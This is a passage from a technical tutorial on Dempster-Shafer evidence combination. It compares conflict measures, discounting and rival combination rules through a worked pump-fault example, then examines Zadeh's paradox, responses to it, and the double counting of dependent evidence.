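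Martin requires a measure of conflict to be zero when reports are identical or when their sets of answers fit inside one another. He multiplies a distance between the two mass functions by a factor that shrinks as more of their sets fit inside one another. For opposing simple support functions, the distance is the square root of (s² + t²)/2, or 0.99 for the two reports of 0.99. Martin offers two versions of the factor, and neither works well when there are only two answers. The lenient version is zero whenever either report leaves any mass uncommitted, so the two reports of 0.99 would show no conflict. The strict version gives them a conflict of 0.495, but the measure jumps to 1 when both reports become certain. Martin acknowledges that the field has not agreed on a measure.

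New proposals keep appearing. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) adds another conflict measure and another way to weight the sources.

### Discounting before combining

The standard remedy for a conflict between unreliable sources is to discount them and then apply Dempster's rule as usual. If each of the two 0.99 reports has a reliability of 0.8, its support falls to 0.792. The conflict mass is then 0.627, and the rule gives

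m(M) = m(W) = 0.792 × 0.208/0.373 = 0.442

m({W, M}) = 0.208 × 0.208/0.373 = 0.116

The uncommitted mass is now 23 times as large as before, and Bel(M) is much less sensitive to the sensor's original support. Raising that support to 0.999 moves Bel(M) only from 0.442 to 0.453. Even with a reliability of 0.99, Bel(M) would rise only to 0.64, instead of 0.909. This is because discounting limits a source's support for any answer to its reliability α, so the source can change the plausibility ratio by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α), which is 5 for a reliability of 0.8.

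The 0.8 is hard to justify. Dempster's rule already lowers trust in each source from 0.99 to about 0.5 when they contradict each other, so a further discount requires a reason to doubt the ratings themselves, such as the 5% chance in the example above.

When no record of reliability exists, Martin suggests estimating it from how far each source's report lies from the others. One of his formulas is α = √(1 − c²), where c is the source's average distance from the rest. For the original three reports on the pump, it gives reliabilities of 0.93 for the sensor, 0.94 for the inspector and 0.78 for the self-test. Discounting the reports by these values and combining them with Dempster's rule gives 0.600 to M and 0.217 to W, with 0.183 uncommitted. Without discounting, the corresponding values are 0.545, 0.318 and 0.136.

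This method gives less weight to whichever source is in the minority. That is reasonable if most sources are sound and their errors are unrelated, but it would be harmful if vibration from a neighbouring machine misled both the sensor and the inspector. With only two sources, the method cannot favour either, because each is equally far from the other.

### Where the rival rules put the conflict mass

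Other authors change the rule instead of the reports. To compare their rules, we can treat the sensor and the inspector as one report that supports M to degree 0.8, and combine it with the self-test, which supports W to degree 0.7. The products, as before, are 0.24 for M, 0.14 for W, 0.06 for the whole frame and 0.56 for the contradiction. Most of the rules start from these four products and differ only in what they do with the 0.56.

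**Dempster's rule** divides the conflicting mass among the other three sets in proportion to their products. M receives 0.305, W 0.178 and the whole frame 0.076.

**Smets's rule** leaves the conflicting mass on the empty set. If "malfunctioning" means "not working", the frame covers every possibility, so mass on the empty set can only reflect conflict. Smets divides by 1 − k only when a decision is needed, so the decision is the same as under Dempster's rule. The practical advantage is that the conflict of 0.56 stays on record until then.

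**Yager's rule**, published by Ronald Yager in 1987, moves the conflicting mass to the whole frame, so the uncommitted mass becomes 0.62. Smarandache and Dezert's *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* describes this as treating the combined result as unreliable to the extent that the sources conflict.

**Dubois and Prade's rule** gives each contradictory product to the union of the two sets involved, on the assumption that at least one of the conflicting sources is right. In a frame with more than two answers, a conflict between "worn bearing" and "leaking seal" would support "bearing or seal". With only two answers, W and M, the union is the whole frame, so the result is the same as Yager's.

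**PCR5**, one of the "proportional conflict redistribution" rules, divides each contradictory product between the sets that produced it, in proportion to their original masses. For the pump, those masses are 0.8 for M and 0.7 for W, so M receives 0.56 × 0.8/1.5 = 0.299 and W receives 0.261. The whole frame receives none of the conflict.

**Murphy's rule**, from *Combining belief functions when evidence conflicts* (Murphy, 2000), first averages the masses instead of starting from these products. The average is 0.4 for M, 0.35 for W and 0.25 uncommitted. Dempster's rule then combines this average with a copy of itself. Averaging alone would never let agreeing reports reinforce each other, since two reports of 0.6 average 0.6.

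The last two columns show how each rule handles the nearly certain reports.

| Rule | M | W | Uncommitted | Uncommitted with 0.99 against 0.99 | Bel(M) with 0.999 for M against 0.99 for W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.545 | 0.318 | 0.136 | 0.005 | 0.909 |
| Smets (0.56 on the empty set) | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| Yager, and Dubois and Prade | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.980 | 0.010 |
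| Murphy | 0.50 | 0.413 | 0.087 | 0.0002 | 0.504 |
| PCR5 | 0.539 | 0.401 | 0.06 | 0.0001 | 0.507 |

All of these rules favor M. When there are just two opposing simple support functions, the rules always favor the answer with the stronger report. They differ in how much belief they give the leading answer and how much they leave uncommitted.

Murphy's rule and PCR5 both remove the jump to 0.909, but they make the other problem worse. When two reports of 0.99 contradict each other, these rules leave even less mass uncommitted than Dempster's rule does, so the result looks even more like a well-founded probability of one half. Only Yager's rule and its equivalent on two answers turn the contradiction into ignorance. Yager's rule also works for two opposed certainties, putting all the mass on the whole frame.

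*Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*, by Florea, Dezert and colleagues, argues for PCR5 on the grounds that the whole frame was not involved in the contradiction and so should receive none of the conflict mass. This is hard to accept if the masses describe the reliability of sources, because the 0.06 on the whole frame is then the chance that neither report is trustworthy. That chance should rise once we learn that at least one of the reports is untrustworthy. Dempster's rule raises it to 0.136, but PCR5 keeps it at 0.06.

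The same interpretation counts against Yager's rule. The 0.56 is the mass on the case where both reports are trustworthy, which we know did not happen. Yager's rule treats this mass as ignorance, which makes sense only if the contradiction casts doubt on the ratings or on the independence of the sources. The earlier calculation with a 5% doubt supports leaving more belief uncommitted, but for the two reports of 0.99 it left only 0.22 uncommitted, compared with 0.98 under Yager's rule.

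*Normalization and the Representation of Nonmonotonic Knowledge in the Theory of Evidence* (2013) examines a different possible requirement, that new evidence should never reduce an existing belief. Dempster's rule meets this requirement when the evidence doesn't conflict. When it does, the belief in M could stay at 0.8 only if M received the entire 0.56, since 0.24 + 0.56 = 0.8. W would also need the entire 0.56 to stay at 0.7. The two beliefs cannot add up to 1.5, so a rule for two answers can keep at most one of them from falling.

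Smarandache and Dezert point out that one can divide the conflict mass in infinitely many ways, each of which defines a rule. Even dividing it "in proportion" can mean several things. Their first version, PCR1, gives the whole frame a share of the conflict mass and yields (0.464, 0.336, 0.20) for the pump. They admit that it has a severe drawback, because a report with no evidence can change the result. Adding such a report to the other two lowers the belief in M from 0.464 to 0.389.

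### The order of the reports

Dempster's rule gives the same answer in any order, and so does Smets's. Yager's rule loses this property. Combining the sensor and the inspector first and the self-test last gives the figures in the table above. If we combine the sensor with the self-test first, the masses are

M: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

W: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28

{W, M}: 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.54

The inspector's report then moves half of the 0.54 to M, and half of the 0.28 on W becomes new conflict:

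M: 0.18 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.45

W: 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14

{W, M}: 0.54 × 0.5 + 0.14 = 0.41

The same three reports give a belief in a malfunction (M) of 0.45 if the sensor and the self-test are combined first, but 0.24 if the self-test comes last. When those two are combined first, the 0.42 of conflict between them is treated as ordinary ignorance, which the inspector's report can then commit to M. If the self-test comes last, its conflict with the other two reports stays uncommitted.

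The order in which an engineer combines reports under Yager's rule can change the diagnosis. Suppose two reports each support M to degree 0.3 and one supports W to degree 0.55. If the report for W comes last, the rule gives M 0.230 and W 0.270, which favors W. If it comes earlier, the rule gives M 0.279 and W 0.270, which favors M.

One solution is to multiply the masses of all the reports together and move the conflict to the whole frame only once, at the end. Florea and colleagues call Yager's rule "quasi-associative", and this procedure restores a single answer, 0.24 for the pump. But the conflict mass grows with the number of reports even when nothing is wrong, so more evidence of the same quality makes the rule less informative. For the ten sensors that split eight to two, Yager's rule applied this way gives M only 0.16 and leaves 0.84 uncommitted. With twenty sensors that split sixteen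 to four, the belief in M drops to 0.026. Dempster's rule approaches certainty of the correct answer as such reports are added.

PCR5 also depends on the order, but less. It gives M 0.560 with the inspector last and 0.539 with the self-test last. Murphy's rule treats all the reports alike if we average them together, but its answer depends on how we group them. Averaging the three original reports and combining the average with itself twice gives M 0.603. If we first merge the sensor and the inspector into a single report of 0.8, the rule gives 0.50, because the self-test then makes up half of the average instead of a third.

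Sulc measured how much the order of combination matters for a neural network that classifies photographs. Three parts of the network each produce a mass function, and Yager's rule combines them. On a set of images with ten categories, changing the order altered the combined masses by a total of 0.002 and did not change the category assigned to any image. On a harder set with a hundred categories, the difference was 0.012. These effects are small because the mass functions conflicted little. The average conflict was 0.022 on the first set and 0.144 on the second, compared with 0.56 for the pump.

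### Comparisons of the rules

Sulc also trained a version of the network with Dempster's rule. Both versions were 94.3% accurate after rounding. On the tenth of the images that human annotators disagreed about most, the average uncommitted mass was 0.044 under Yager's rule and 0.005 under Dempster's. Both versions ranked the images from clear to doubtful about equally well, so Dempster's rule had kept the information about which images were doubtful but compressed it into very small numbers. Dempster's version was better at recognising images unlike any in the training set, scoring 0.912 against 0.860 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, it needed a safeguard against dividing by numbers close to zero, because training relies on rates of change that become huge when k is near 1.

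Students in Curley's experiment on a fictional murder divided in a similar way. When pieces of evidence pointed to different suspects, most continued to support those suspects. A minority withdrew support and became more undecided, which matches Yager's rule.

Neither result shows which response is right. Tammet and colleagues tried to find out by simulating situations in which the correct probability is known. In one of them, two sources contradict each other, at most one has decisive evidence, and a fair coin decides the answer if neither does. A method's score is the average number of doublings per round in the money of a gambler who bets at even odds according to the method's probabilities. Dempster's rule scored 0.227, the best possible, when the uncommitted mass was split equally between the answers. The belief from Dempster's rule alone scored 0.171. Using the product s(1 − t) as the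 probability of the supported answer lost the gambler money, with a score of −0.068.

That product is the belief that Yager's rule gives to M, 0.24 for the pump. The comparison is a little unfair to Yager's rule, since a sensible user would also split the uncommitted mass. For the pump, that would give a probability of 0.55 instead of the correct 0.614 in this simulation, and the user would lose only about 0.01 doublings per round. The simulation is also designed to satisfy the assumptions of Dempster's rule. It shows how much a user loses by abandoning the rule when those assumptions hold, but provides little evidence of how often they do.

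In another simulation, one search looks for passages that support a claim, and an independent search looks for passages that contradict it. If their chances of success are s and t, the probability that the first succeeds and the second fails is s(1 − t). No division is needed, because both searches can succeed at once. For inputs of 0.8 and 0.7, this probability is 0.24, whereas in the other simulation the chance that only the supporting source is decisive is 0.545. The inputs are the same in both simulations, so choosing the rule requires knowing whether both reports can be right.

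Florea and colleagues favor replacing Dempster's rule when sources may conflict. In one simulated run, they combined 25 reports about an object that could be any of 135 known targets, and each report had a 30% chance of being false. Dempster's rule, PCR5 and two other rules all identified the correct target. Florea and colleagues criticise Dempster's rule for giving almost all the probability to that target and almost none to a very similar one. But judging whether that confidence was excessive would take many runs and a count of how often each rule's confident answers were wrong.

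### Choosing a rule for the pump

Martin recommends choosing a rule by listing one's assumptions about whether the frame is complete, whether the sources are independent, and whether all or only some of them are reliable. *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) follows the same approach and reserves Dempster's rule for sources that are distinct and reliable.

El-Mahassni (2019), in *A protocol for selecting a rule of combination*, turns this into three questions for analysts who combine reports of cyber attacks:

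1. Could the true answer be missing from the frame? If so, use Smets's rule.
2. Is at least one report unreliable? If so, use the disjunctive rule, which gives every product to the union of the two sets.
3. Do any parts of the reports contradict each other? If so, use Yager's rule, and otherwise use Dempster's.

This protocol does not suit a frame with two answers. If an engineer answers yes to the second question, the disjunctive rule combines the reports of 0.8 for M and 0.7 for W into a mass of 1 on the whole frame, which is the same result as having no reports. The protocol also recommends Dempster's rule only when k is 0, and in that case Yager's rule gives the same result because there is nothing to normalise.

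Daniel's *Several Notes on Belief Combination* gives more useful advice, which is to choose a rule based on the reason for a conflict, since its size alone is not enough to determine the reason. Daniel considers Dempster's rule correct for independent and reliable reports, however much they conflict, unless the conflict is total. He would use another rule if the sources' reliability is unknown, and some form of averaging if the sources are highly dependent. He also warns that a small k does not make Dempster's rule safe, because dependent or unreliable sources can agree.

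How to treat the pump's conflict depends on its cause. If the self-test's software may be out of date, discounting its support from 0.7 to 0.56 and applying Dempster's rule gives 0.638 to M and 0.203 to W, and leaves 0.159 uncommitted. If the self-test ran in the morning and the sensor took its reading in the afternoon, the pump may have failed in between and both may be right. Martin advises against combining sources that did not observe the same thing, so the engineer should rely on the afternoon's evidence. If the engineer can find no explanation and the ratings come from long service records, the conflict is one of the failures to be expected from those records, and the original 0.545 for M needs no change.

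## Zadeh's example and the choice of hypotheses

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule is a medical example by Lotfi Zadeh, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded fuzzy logic. It goes back to a memo he wrote in 1979. Two doctors examine the same patient, who has exactly one of three illnesses: meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first doctor gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour. The second gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. The products are:

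| | Second doctor: concussion (0.99) | Second doctor: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| **First doctor: meningitis (0.99)** | contradiction: 0.9801 | contradiction: 0.0099 |
| **First doctor: tumour (0.01)** | contradiction: 0.0099 | tumour: 0.0001 |

The conflict mass k is 0.9999. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the remaining 0.0001, which is assigned to a tumour, by 1 − k. The combined belief in a tumour is therefore 1, even though both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025), which recommends possibility theory instead, objects that "insignificant agreement is artificially amplified to complete certainty".

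The two contradictory pump reports of 0.99 conflicted almost as much as the sources in Zadeh's example (k = 0.9801), but combining them gave the two diagnoses equal belief. Zadeh's result requires a third hypothesis that neither source rules out.

### What the zeros do

The first doctor puts no mass on any set that contains concussion, so concussion has a plausibility of 0. The second doctor does the same for meningitis. Each has ruled out the other's diagnosis, so only a tumour remains possible.

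The belief in a tumour is 1 whatever positive masses the two doctors give it. Dezert and Smarandache point this out in *DSmT*, a survey of their own rival theory, and consider it absurd. But if the first doctor were evenly split between meningitis and a tumour, and the second between concussion and a tumour, concluding that the patient has a tumour would look like ordinary elimination, and the logic is the same as in Zadeh's version.

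The result changes quickly if each doctor gives a little mass to the other's diagnosis and takes it from their own:

| Mass on the other doctor's diagnosis | Mass on own diagnosis | Combined belief in tumour | Combined belief in meningitis (same for concussion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 0.98999 | 0.835 | 0.083 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 0.336 | 0.332 |
| 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.048 | 0.476 |
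| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.497 |

With 0.001, for example, the surviving products are 0.989 × 0.001 = 0.000989 for meningitis, the same for concussion, and 0.0001 for a tumour. The tumour's share is 0.0001/0.002078, or about 0.05. Leaving some mass uncommitted has a similar effect. If we discount both doctors by only 1%, the belief in a tumour falls to 0.015.

Few doctors could say whether an illness they didn't mention should get a mass of 0 or 0.0001, but the combined belief in a tumour is 1 with the first value and about a third with the second. A doctor who names two illnesses out of three has probably not ruled out the third. If so, a mass of 0 for the third misrepresents the doctor's opinion before anyone applies Dempster's rule.

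Sometimes the zeros are literally true. Suppose the patient's file has a smudged entry that must read either "meningitis" or "tumour", with chances of 0.99 and 0.01. An entry by someone else must read either "concussion" or "tumour", with the same chances. If both entries are true, the patient has a tumour, however improbable that reading was for each entry alone. Ordinary probability gives the same answer. If the first doctor's findings never occur with concussion and the second's never occur with meningitis, only a tumour can explain both, as long as its prior probability isn't zero.

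The 0.99 in the example could also naturally be read as the proportion of patients with these symptoms who have meningitis. It would then be a frequency of the illness itself, and Shafer's conditions do not allow Dempster's rule to combine two belief functions based on such frequencies.

### A veto that no later report can undo

On any frame, Dempster's rule makes the combined plausibility of a single answer proportional to the product of the plausibilities that the sources give it. If one source gives an answer zero plausibility, its combined plausibility therefore stays zero whatever the other sources report. Suppose ten independent specialists follow the first doctor, and each supports concussion to degree 0.99 and leaves 0.01 uncommitted. The combined masses are still the first doctor's, 0.99 for meningitis and 0.01 for a tumour. If the first doctor had left just 0.001 uncommitted, two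 specialists would have raised the belief in concussion to 0.91.

Such a veto is easy to notice on the pump's two-answer frame, because a source can give "working" a plausibility of 0 only by putting a mass of 1 on "malfunctioning". With three answers, a source can veto one without putting a mass of 1 on either of the others.

Vetoes can also add up until no answer is left. Dezert and Smarandache combine three sources on the answers A, B and C, none of which gives more than 0.8 to any answer:

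| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Second source | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Third source | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The first two sources make A certain, and the third rules it out, so k is 1 and the rule gives no result. When all the sources put their mass on single answers, the rule fails if every answer receives a zero from at least one of them, as Dezert and Smarandache describe in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*. Their classes of counter-examples are infinite because the other numbers can take any value. If we discount each of the three sources by 1%, the rule gives 0.43 to A, 0.37 to B and 0.19 to C.

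An engineer who assigns masses to several faults should confirm that each fault with a plausibility of 0 is impossible. If one might be possible, the engineer should leave some mass on the whole frame.

### Merging hypotheses before combining

Suppose the hospital only wants to know whether the patient has a tumour, and uses the frame {tumour, no tumour}. Each doctor now gives 0.01 to "tumour" and 0.99 to "no tumour", and the rule gives

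Bel(tumour) = 0.01 × 0.01/(0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0001/0.9802 = 0.0001

The conflict mass is now only 0.0198. Combining the same doctors' opinions makes a tumour certain on one frame and almost impossible on the other. If we combine the reports on the three illnesses first and merge the hypotheses afterwards, the belief in a tumour stays at 1.

Merging first discards the doctors' reasons for thinking that there is no tumour. The first thinks the patient has meningitis, which the second has ruled out, and the second thinks the patient has concussion, which the first has ruled out. On the merged frame, these incompatible reasons look like agreement. Merging before combining is safe if, whenever two sets of answers from different sources each contain a detailed version of the same merged answer, they have at least one such version in common. This condition fails here because {meningitis}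 and {concussion} each contain a version of "no tumour" but have no illness in common.

So if the zeros are literal, the frame with three illnesses is correct and the merged one loses essential information. If they are not, the merged frame avoids the damage only because it contains no zeros, and its answer of 0.0001 may still be wrong. Suppose 1% of such patients have tumours and each doctor's 0.01 repeats that figure. The findings then give no evidence for or against a tumour, so its probability should remain 1%.

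### One fault or two

The choice of frame also matters for the pump. Suppose a technician's report supports a seal fault to degree 0.9, and an independent pressure test supports a valve fault to degree 0.9. If only one fault can occur, the frame is {working, seal fault, valve fault}. The conflict between the two reports is k = 0.81, and the remaining products are 0.09 for each fault and 0.01 for the whole frame. Dividing by 1 − k = 0.19 gives a belief of 0.18/0.19 ≈ 0.947 in a malfunction.

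If both faults can occur together, the frame needs four answers: working, seal fault only, valve fault only, and both. The technician's 0.9 goes on {seal fault only, both}, and the pressure test's 0.9 goes on {valve fault only, both}. These sets overlap, so there is no conflict. The pump is malfunctioning unless both reports are uninformative, so the belief in a malfunction is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

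| | Only one fault can occur | Both can occur |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict mass k | 0.81 | 0 |
| Belief in a seal fault | 0.474 | 0.9 |
| Belief in a valve fault | 0.474 | 0.9 |
| Belief in both faults | 0 | 0.81 |
| Belief in a malfunction | 0.947 | 0.99 |
| Plausibility of "working" | 0.053 | 0.01 |

The two beliefs in a malfunction are close, but an engineer deciding which parts to order will care about the first rows. If only one fault can be present, each part is about as likely as not to need replacing, whereas if both can be present, both parts probably do. A leaking seal doesn't prevent a valve from sticking, so the second frame describes most pumps better.

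On the frame {W, M}, each report supports M to degree 0.9, and together they support it to degree 0.99. This is right if both faults can occur and too high if only one can. Someone who uses the smaller frame has therefore made an assumption about whether both faults can occur, even though the frame doesn't include the faults.

### Zadeh's objection to normalisation

Zadeh blamed normalisation. In *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986), he explains belief functions using databases. Each row describes one individual, and an entry can be a set, such as an age known only to lie between 22 and 26. The mass on a set is the share of rows that have that set as their entry.

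Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, which dates from 1986, treat two sources as two columns of entries about the same individuals. They hold that one may combine the sources only if the entries can be arranged so that the columns overlap in every row. With 100 rows for Zadeh's patient, the first column has 99 entries of "meningitis" and one of "tumour", and the second has 99 of "concussion" and one of "tumour". At best, the two "tumour" entries share a row and the other 99 rows are contradictory. On this view, the rule should give no result because of this contradiction, which normalisation hides.

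The test rules out far more than Zadeh's example. In another case from the same paper, one source gives two exclusive answers probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, the other gives them 1/3 and 2/3, and the two sources fail the test. No two different probability distributions on the same answers pass it. The pump's sensor and self-test also fail, because the sensor's column has 60 entries of {M} and the self-test's has 70 of {W}, so at least 30 of the 100 rows must contain both {M} and {W}.

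Two opposing reports of degrees s and t pass Zadeh's test only if s + t is at most 1. This is also the condition for a single probability of malfunction to satisfy both reports when we read them as lower bounds. *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yen, 2013) shows more generally that if no probability distribution satisfies the bounds from both sources, the two columns cannot match. Zadeh's test therefore depends on reading belief as a bound on probability, which Shafer rejects.

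Yen proposes a different database, in which each column covers only the individuals to whom that source's evidence applies. One column might cover employees in the accounting department and another employees in California, so combining them gives information about accounting employees in California. Yen proves that a consistent table then exists whenever at least one set from the first source overlaps one from the second, which is also when Dempster's rule gives an answer.

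In Zadeh's example, the first doctor's findings might occur in 100 people, of whom 99 have meningitis and one has a tumour. The second doctor's findings might also occur in 100 people, of whom 99 have concussion and one has a tumour. Anyone with both sets of findings belongs to both groups. That person can't have concussion, because nobody in the first group does, or meningitis, because nobody in the second group does, so they must have a tumour. The figures are consistent if the same tumour patient belongs to both groups, which then contain 199 people in total. Yen acknowledges that the combined numbers in other cases require further assumptions about independence, but here the proportions alone determine the diagnosis.

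### Haenni's reply and the answer to it

In 2005 Rolf Haenni argued that the fault lay in Zadeh's model, not in the rule, and suggested two other models. In the first, the patient can have more than one illness. The first doctor's 0.99 then supports "has meningitis" without excluding concussion, and none of the products is contradictory. The resulting belief is 0.99 in meningitis, 0.99 in concussion and about 0.02 in a tumour. The second model discounts both doctors by 20%. With Zadeh's numbers, this gives 0.440 each to meningitis and concussion and 0.009 to a tumour, with 0.111 uncommitted.

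Dezert and Smarandache replied that Haenni had solved a modified example and left the original one open. They offered a version with the same masses in which the answers cannot overlap, because an unknown number must be a multiple of 3, one more than a multiple of 3, or two more. This version blocks Haenni's first model, but it also makes Dempster's answer look more reasonable, because if one reliable source rules out the second possibility and another rules out the first, the third must be true.

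Dezert and Smarandache also gave Haenni an example that puts some of the mass on a set of answers. The first source gives 0.99 to A and 0.01 to {C, D}, and the second gives 0.99 to B and 0.01 to {C, D}. Dempster's rule puts all the mass on {C, D}. Haenni answered that the first source had excluded B and the second had excluded A. Dezert and Smarandache say this confuses objective with subjective probability, because a human expert's zero reflects only what that expert knows. That is a good reason not to record the expert's opinion as a zero, but it doesn't show that the rule mishandles a zero once someone has asserted it.

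They object that Haenni gave no reason for choosing a discount of 20% over 15% or 22%. The choice makes little difference here, since the belief in a tumour is 0.0094 with a discount of 15% and 0.0089 with one of 22%. They add that reliable sources can conflict. For example, one professor may call a student very good and another very bad, because the first teaches mathematics and the second English. But these professors are answering different questions, so a frame that separates the two subjects would remove the conflict. Haenni recommended this kind of remodelling.

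*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) also supports the modelling explanation, attributing the counterintuitive results to using the rule on experts who are not fully reliable, although the rule assumes they are.

Several of the critics promote a rival theory. Zadeh developed possibility theory, which *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* recommends. Dezert and Smarandache developed Dezert-Smarandache theory (DSmT) and designed PCR5, the rule that divides each contradiction between the answers that produced it. This doesn't make their examples wrong, but they usually judge the rules by which result seems more acceptable, and that is the point in dispute.

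### Adding an answer that no evidence counts against

Shafer notes that normalisation is never needed if the frame includes an answer that none of the evidence counts against. Suppose the patient may have some other illness, and neither doctor's findings count against it. The first doctor's masses then become 0.99 on {meningitis, other} and 0.01 on {tumour, other}, and the second's become 0.99 on {concussion, other} and 0.01 on {tumour, other}. Every pair of sets now shares "other". The rule gives 0.9999 to "other" and 0.0001 to {tumour, other}, so the belief in a tumour is 0 and its plausibility is 0.0001.

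The former conflict mass now supports an illness that neither doctor named. This is sensible if such an illness is a real possibility, because only that illness is compatible with both leading findings. Just adding "other" to the list has no effect if the doctors' masses stay on the three named illnesses, since both doctors then rule out "other". For the pump, "working" and "malfunctioning" cover every possibility. A third answer would receive the conflict mass of 0.56, but we would have to rule it out, so the division by 0.44 would return.

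A version of Zadeh's example for dst, a package for the statistical language R, also keeps Dempster's rule but changes the model. It uses a small belief network, which represents several questions and the relations between them. The first doctor chooses between meningitis and a tumour, the second chooses between concussion and a tumour, and a third question asks which of the three illnesses the patient has. The network requires only that at least one doctor's diagnosis be correct. The results are:

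| Set of illnesses | Mass |
|---|---|
| {meningitis, concussion} | 0.9801 |
| {meningitis, tumour} | 0.0099 |
| {concussion, tumour} | 0.0099 |
| {tumour} | 0.0001 |

Meningitis and concussion each have a plausibility of 0.99, and a tumour has a plausibility of about 0.02. Most people would find this a fair summary of two doctors who disagree. A zero from one doctor no longer rules out an illness, because that doctor may be the one who is wrong.

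However, the same relation would weaken reports that agree. If both doctors gave 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour, belief in meningitis would fall to 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. For the pump, the sensor's 0.6 and the inspector's 0.5 would combine to only 0.3, because a malfunction would follow only if both sources were trustworthy. The network therefore suits a case where we suspect one of the doctors is wrong, but it is a poor general method for combining evidence.

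### A second source that changes nothing

Tchamova and Dezert, in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, present a case that they consider more damaging than Zadeh's, because it doesn't depend on high conflict. The first source gives a to the answer A and 1 − a to {A, B}. The second gives b₁ to {A, B}, b₂ to the whole frame {A, B, C}, and the rest to C. Then

k = 1 − b₁ − b₂

m(A) = a(b₁ + b₂)/(b₁ + b₂) = a

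m({A, B}) = (1 − a)(b₁ + b₂)/(b₁ + b₂) = 1 − a

For any k below 1, the combined masses equal those of the first source, even though the second source is informative and disagrees with the first.

For the pump, let A be a seal fault, B a valve fault and C "working". Suppose one engineer is certain that the pump is malfunctioning and gives 0.6 to the seal and 0.4 to {seal, valve}. A colleague gives 0.2 to {seal, valve}, 0.7 to "working" and 0.1 to the whole frame. Dempster's rule then gives 0.6 to the seal and 0.4 to {seal, valve}, the same masses the first engineer assigned. The colleague's evidence concerns only whether the pump works, which the first engineer already claims to know, so it does not help distinguish a seal fault from a valve fault.

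Tchamova and Dezert attribute this defence to a "devil's advocate" and reject it. In their view, the first source's certainty reflects only its partial knowledge, so nobody should treat it as final when the second source is equally reliable. They prefer PCR5, which in the pump example assigns 0.404 to "working", 0.374 to the seal and 0.222 to {seal, valve}.

Their premise is reasonable, but it contradicts the masses they chose. If the first engineer could be mistaken about the malfunction, they should have assigned some mass to the whole frame. Discounting the first engineer by 1% gives "working" a belief of 0.023, and discounting by 10% gives 0.189. PCR5 lets the colleague overrule the first engineer even though no one has specified how likely the first engineer is to be wrong.

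The same paper offers a proof that "Dempster-Shafer Theory is wrong". It argues that the theory lets each source claim absolute truth, but that the rule breaks down when two sources claim incompatible truths. Two sources cannot both be infallible and disagree, so a k of 1 shows that at least one of the mass functions is mistaken, not that the theory contradicts itself. Ordinary probability also gives no result when two pieces of evidence together rule out every hypothesis.

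### The Z-box

Some critics have tried to settle the question with a circuit. In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han connect a 6-volt battery to three lamps, A, B and C, through two sub-circuits that they can switch on separately. They use the version of Zadeh's example with masses of 0.9 and 0.1, and take each lamp's share of the total current as its mass. The hypotheses in the frame are that A, B or C shines most strongly.

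| Sub-circuits switched on | Current in A | Current in B | Current in C | Shares of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32.5 mA | 0 | 3.6 mA | 0.9, 0, 0.1 |
| Second | 0 | 32.5 mA | 3.6 mA | 0, 0.9, 0.1 |
| Both | 32.5 mA | 32.5 mA | 6.9 mA | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 |

The figures for both sub-circuits together come from a simulation in circuit-design software. Dempster's rule would give lamp C a mass of 1, but C is the dimmest of the three lamps. Dezert and colleagues conclude that the physical process contradicts the rule and supports Zadeh's intuition.

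They also observe that the result matches simple averaging. This is expected because the currents from the two sub-circuits add up in each lamp and the two totals are equal, so the combined shares are the averages of the separate ones. Similarly, if 60% of the pumps in one batch and 40% in another batch of equal size are faulty, then half of all the pumps are faulty, and nobody would use Dempster's rule to calculate that proportion.

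The experiment does not meet the assumptions of Dempster's rule, which requires two uncertain reports about one fixed fact. The 0.9 measures the share of the first sub-circuit's current that lamp A receives, not the probability that A is the brightest lamp. When only that sub-circuit is on, A is certainly the brightest. Switching on the second sub-circuit changes the fact in question, because A and B become equally bright and the frame no longer has exactly one true answer. The zeros also measure current. The first sub-circuit sends none to lamp B, but this is no evidence that B will stay dark when another circuit supplies it.

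Dezert and colleagues set aside the question of how to interpret the masses, but the experiment cannot test the rule without an answer to it. Dezert and Smarandache (2009) had already written in *An introduction to DSmT* that when masses come from objective probabilities, probability theory is sufficient and both Dempster-Shafer theory and their own become "useless". That argument applies to the experiment, because measured shares of a current are objective proportions.

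## What happens when evidence is dependent

Suppose a maintenance system receives the sensor's fault reading twice, once from the sensor's log and once from a daily summary that copies the log. Combining the two entries by Dempster's rule raises the belief in a malfunction from 0.6 to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, although the second entry contains no new evidence. A third entry copied from the log raises it to 0.936, and a fourth to 0.974.

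Double counting can also reverse a diagnosis. Combining the sensor and the self-test gives 0.310 to M and 0.483 to W, so "working" is ahead. Counting the sensor's reading twice changes these values to 0.612 for M and 0.272 for W.

Shenoy (2025), in *On Distinct Belief Functions in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, calls knowledge "idempotent" if combining it with itself changes nothing. Counting such knowledge twice does no harm. On the pump's frame, only four mass functions have this property: no evidence, even odds, certainty of one answer, and certainty of the other. Any other report gets stronger when it is counted twice.

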